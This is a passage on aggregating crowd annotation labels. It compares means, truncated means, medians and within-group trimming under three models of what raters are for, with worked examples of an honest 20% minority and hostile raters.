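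Whether a company should discard the labels of an honest minority depends on why it asks people for labels. The answer differs under each of three models of annotation.

Under the extension model, raters apply the designers' judgment to more cases than the designers could handle themselves. The correct label is the one the designers would have chosen, so a rater who disagrees with them is wrong, and trimming is a reasonable way to remove occasional slips. Trimming is a poor response to a steady minority of 20%, because such a split often means that the guidelines are unclear, and the designers might side with the minority if they looked. Trimming first would hide the disagreement from the designers, who could otherwise settle it by judging a few of the disputed cases, like the organiser in Steinhardt and colleagues' method.

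Under the evidence model, raters help establish a fact that doesn't depend on their opinions, such as whether a recommended dose of a drug is safe. Nobody has a right to influence the result, and a report matters only as evidence of that fact. Theorists designed trimming for this case, and it is the case trimming suits best. Trimming still requires that the minority isn't better informed than the majority. If two of ten raters are pharmacists and only they notice that the dose is dangerous, a truncated mean with k′ = 2 discards both warnings. The company should then give more weight to expertise, or ask only pharmacists.

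Under the authority model, raters represent the people the system will affect, and their views help determine what it should do. This model applies to questions such as how offensive a joke about a religion is. A believer who finds the joke very offensive has not made a measurement error, and discarding that rating as an outlier excludes the view of someone the company claimed to consult.

One defence of the median is that it treats minorities no worse than majority voting does in any democracy. This argument is good for a single decision that everybody must share. It is weaker when the same minority loses on thousands of items, and it doesn't justify a company presenting a truncated mean as the average view of the public. A weakness of the authority model is that nobody elected the raters. A panel of contractors represents the public only if the company recruits it for that purpose.

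The three models also differ on how to treat raters who contradict themselves. A designer could retrain them, and someone using the labels as evidence could give theirs less weight. If raters hold authority, a hesitant rater has as much right to a say as a confident one, although a random label doesn't express anyone's view. Removing hesitant raters makes the panel's verdict stricter, and in this model that is a political choice.

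### A minority of 20%

Suppose a panel rates how offensive a joke is, from 0 to 10. Of the honest raters, 80% give it a 2 and 20% give it a 9, so their average is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 9 = 3.4. The table compares a panel of 100 honest raters with two panels in which ten of the 100 are hostile. They report either 0 to play the offence down or 10 to exaggerate it:

| Rule | All honest | Ten hostile reports of 0 | Ten hostile reports of 10 |
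|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.40 | 3.06 | 4.06 |
| Truncated mean, k′ = 10 | 2.88 | 2.70 | 3.58 |
| Truncated mean, k′ = 20 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.93 |
| Median | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

When all the raters are honest, the mean is the only one of these rules that returns their average. A truncated mean with k′ = 10 discards half of the 9s, and with k′ = 20 it discards them all. If the company withholds jokes with a score of 3 or more, the mean withholds this one, while both truncated means and the median let it through. In general, if a minority at one end of the scale makes up a share m of the panel and the rule trims a share t at each end, the minority's share of the remaining reports is

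(m − t) / (1 − 2t)

as long as t is less than m. A minority of 20% falls to 16.7% if the rule trims 5% at each end, to 12.5% at 10%, to 7.1% at 15% and to nothing at 20%.

The middle column shows that trimming can do more harm than the attack. The ten zeros lower the mean by 0.34. Trimming ten reports at each end removes the zeros but also ten of the 18 honest 9s, which leaves the result 0.70 too low. Trimming helps in the last column, where the hostile raters are at the minority's end of the scale and fill the places trimmed from the top. A company that knows there are ten adversaries, but not what they want, therefore can't tell whether a truncated mean with k′ = 10 is better or worse than the plain mean.

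We also can't tell from the scores whether the 20 reports of 9 in the first column are honest. If they came from a campaign against the joke, the right answer is 2, which a truncated mean with k′ = 20 gives exactly. If they are honest, the right answer under the authority model is 3.4.

### Trimming within groups

The company could instead trim each group separately and then weight the results by the groups' shares of the population. Suppose the 9s all come from believers, who make up 20% of the public. The panel has 20 people who say they are believers, including two of the ten hostile raters who report 0, and 80 who say they are not, including the other eight. If the company trims a tenth of each group at both ends, it removes all the zeros. The believers' result is 9, the others' is 2, and the combined score is 3.4, the same as the honest raters' average.

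This works only if adversaries can't choose their group. If all ten claim to be believers, that group has 18 honest members and ten hostile ones. Trimming three reports at each end leaves seven zeros among the remaining 22, and the group's result falls to 6.14. The combined score is then 2.83, worse than the 3.06 from a plain mean of the whole panel. The company could guard against this by trimming ten reports at each end in every group, but it would then need more than 20 people in each group and would keep only eight of the 28 reports in the believers' group.

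The smaller the group, the fewer adversaries it takes to control it. If a group makes up a share s of the honest raters and all the adversaries join it, they outnumber its honest members once their share of the whole panel exceeds

s / (1 + s)

A group of 20% withstands adversaries until they make up 16.7% of the panel, and a group of 5% until they make up 4.8%, while a median of the whole panel withstands almost 50%. Fixed population shares still limit the damage. Adversaries who completely take over the believers' group can lower its result from 9 to 0, but the combined score falls only from 3.4 to 1.6.

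The company can make such a takeover harder by recruiting more people from small groups than their share of the population and by checking that raters belong to the groups they claim. It can often check a rater's country or language, but hardly their religion. The fairness audit illustrates the difficulty, although its groups are the people the comments are about, not the auditors. The adversaries could choose how many of their invented cases belonged to each group, and Biswas and colleagues point out that the resulting reports look like those of an honest auditor with unusual cases. In their main tests, combining the rates for each group separately did not protect the median or the truncated mean.

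Trimming within groups also protects only minorities that the company has thought to list. If the 20% who find the joke offensive are spread evenly over the listed groups, they make up 20% of each group, and trimming a fifth of the reports at each end removes all of theirs, just as it would without groups.
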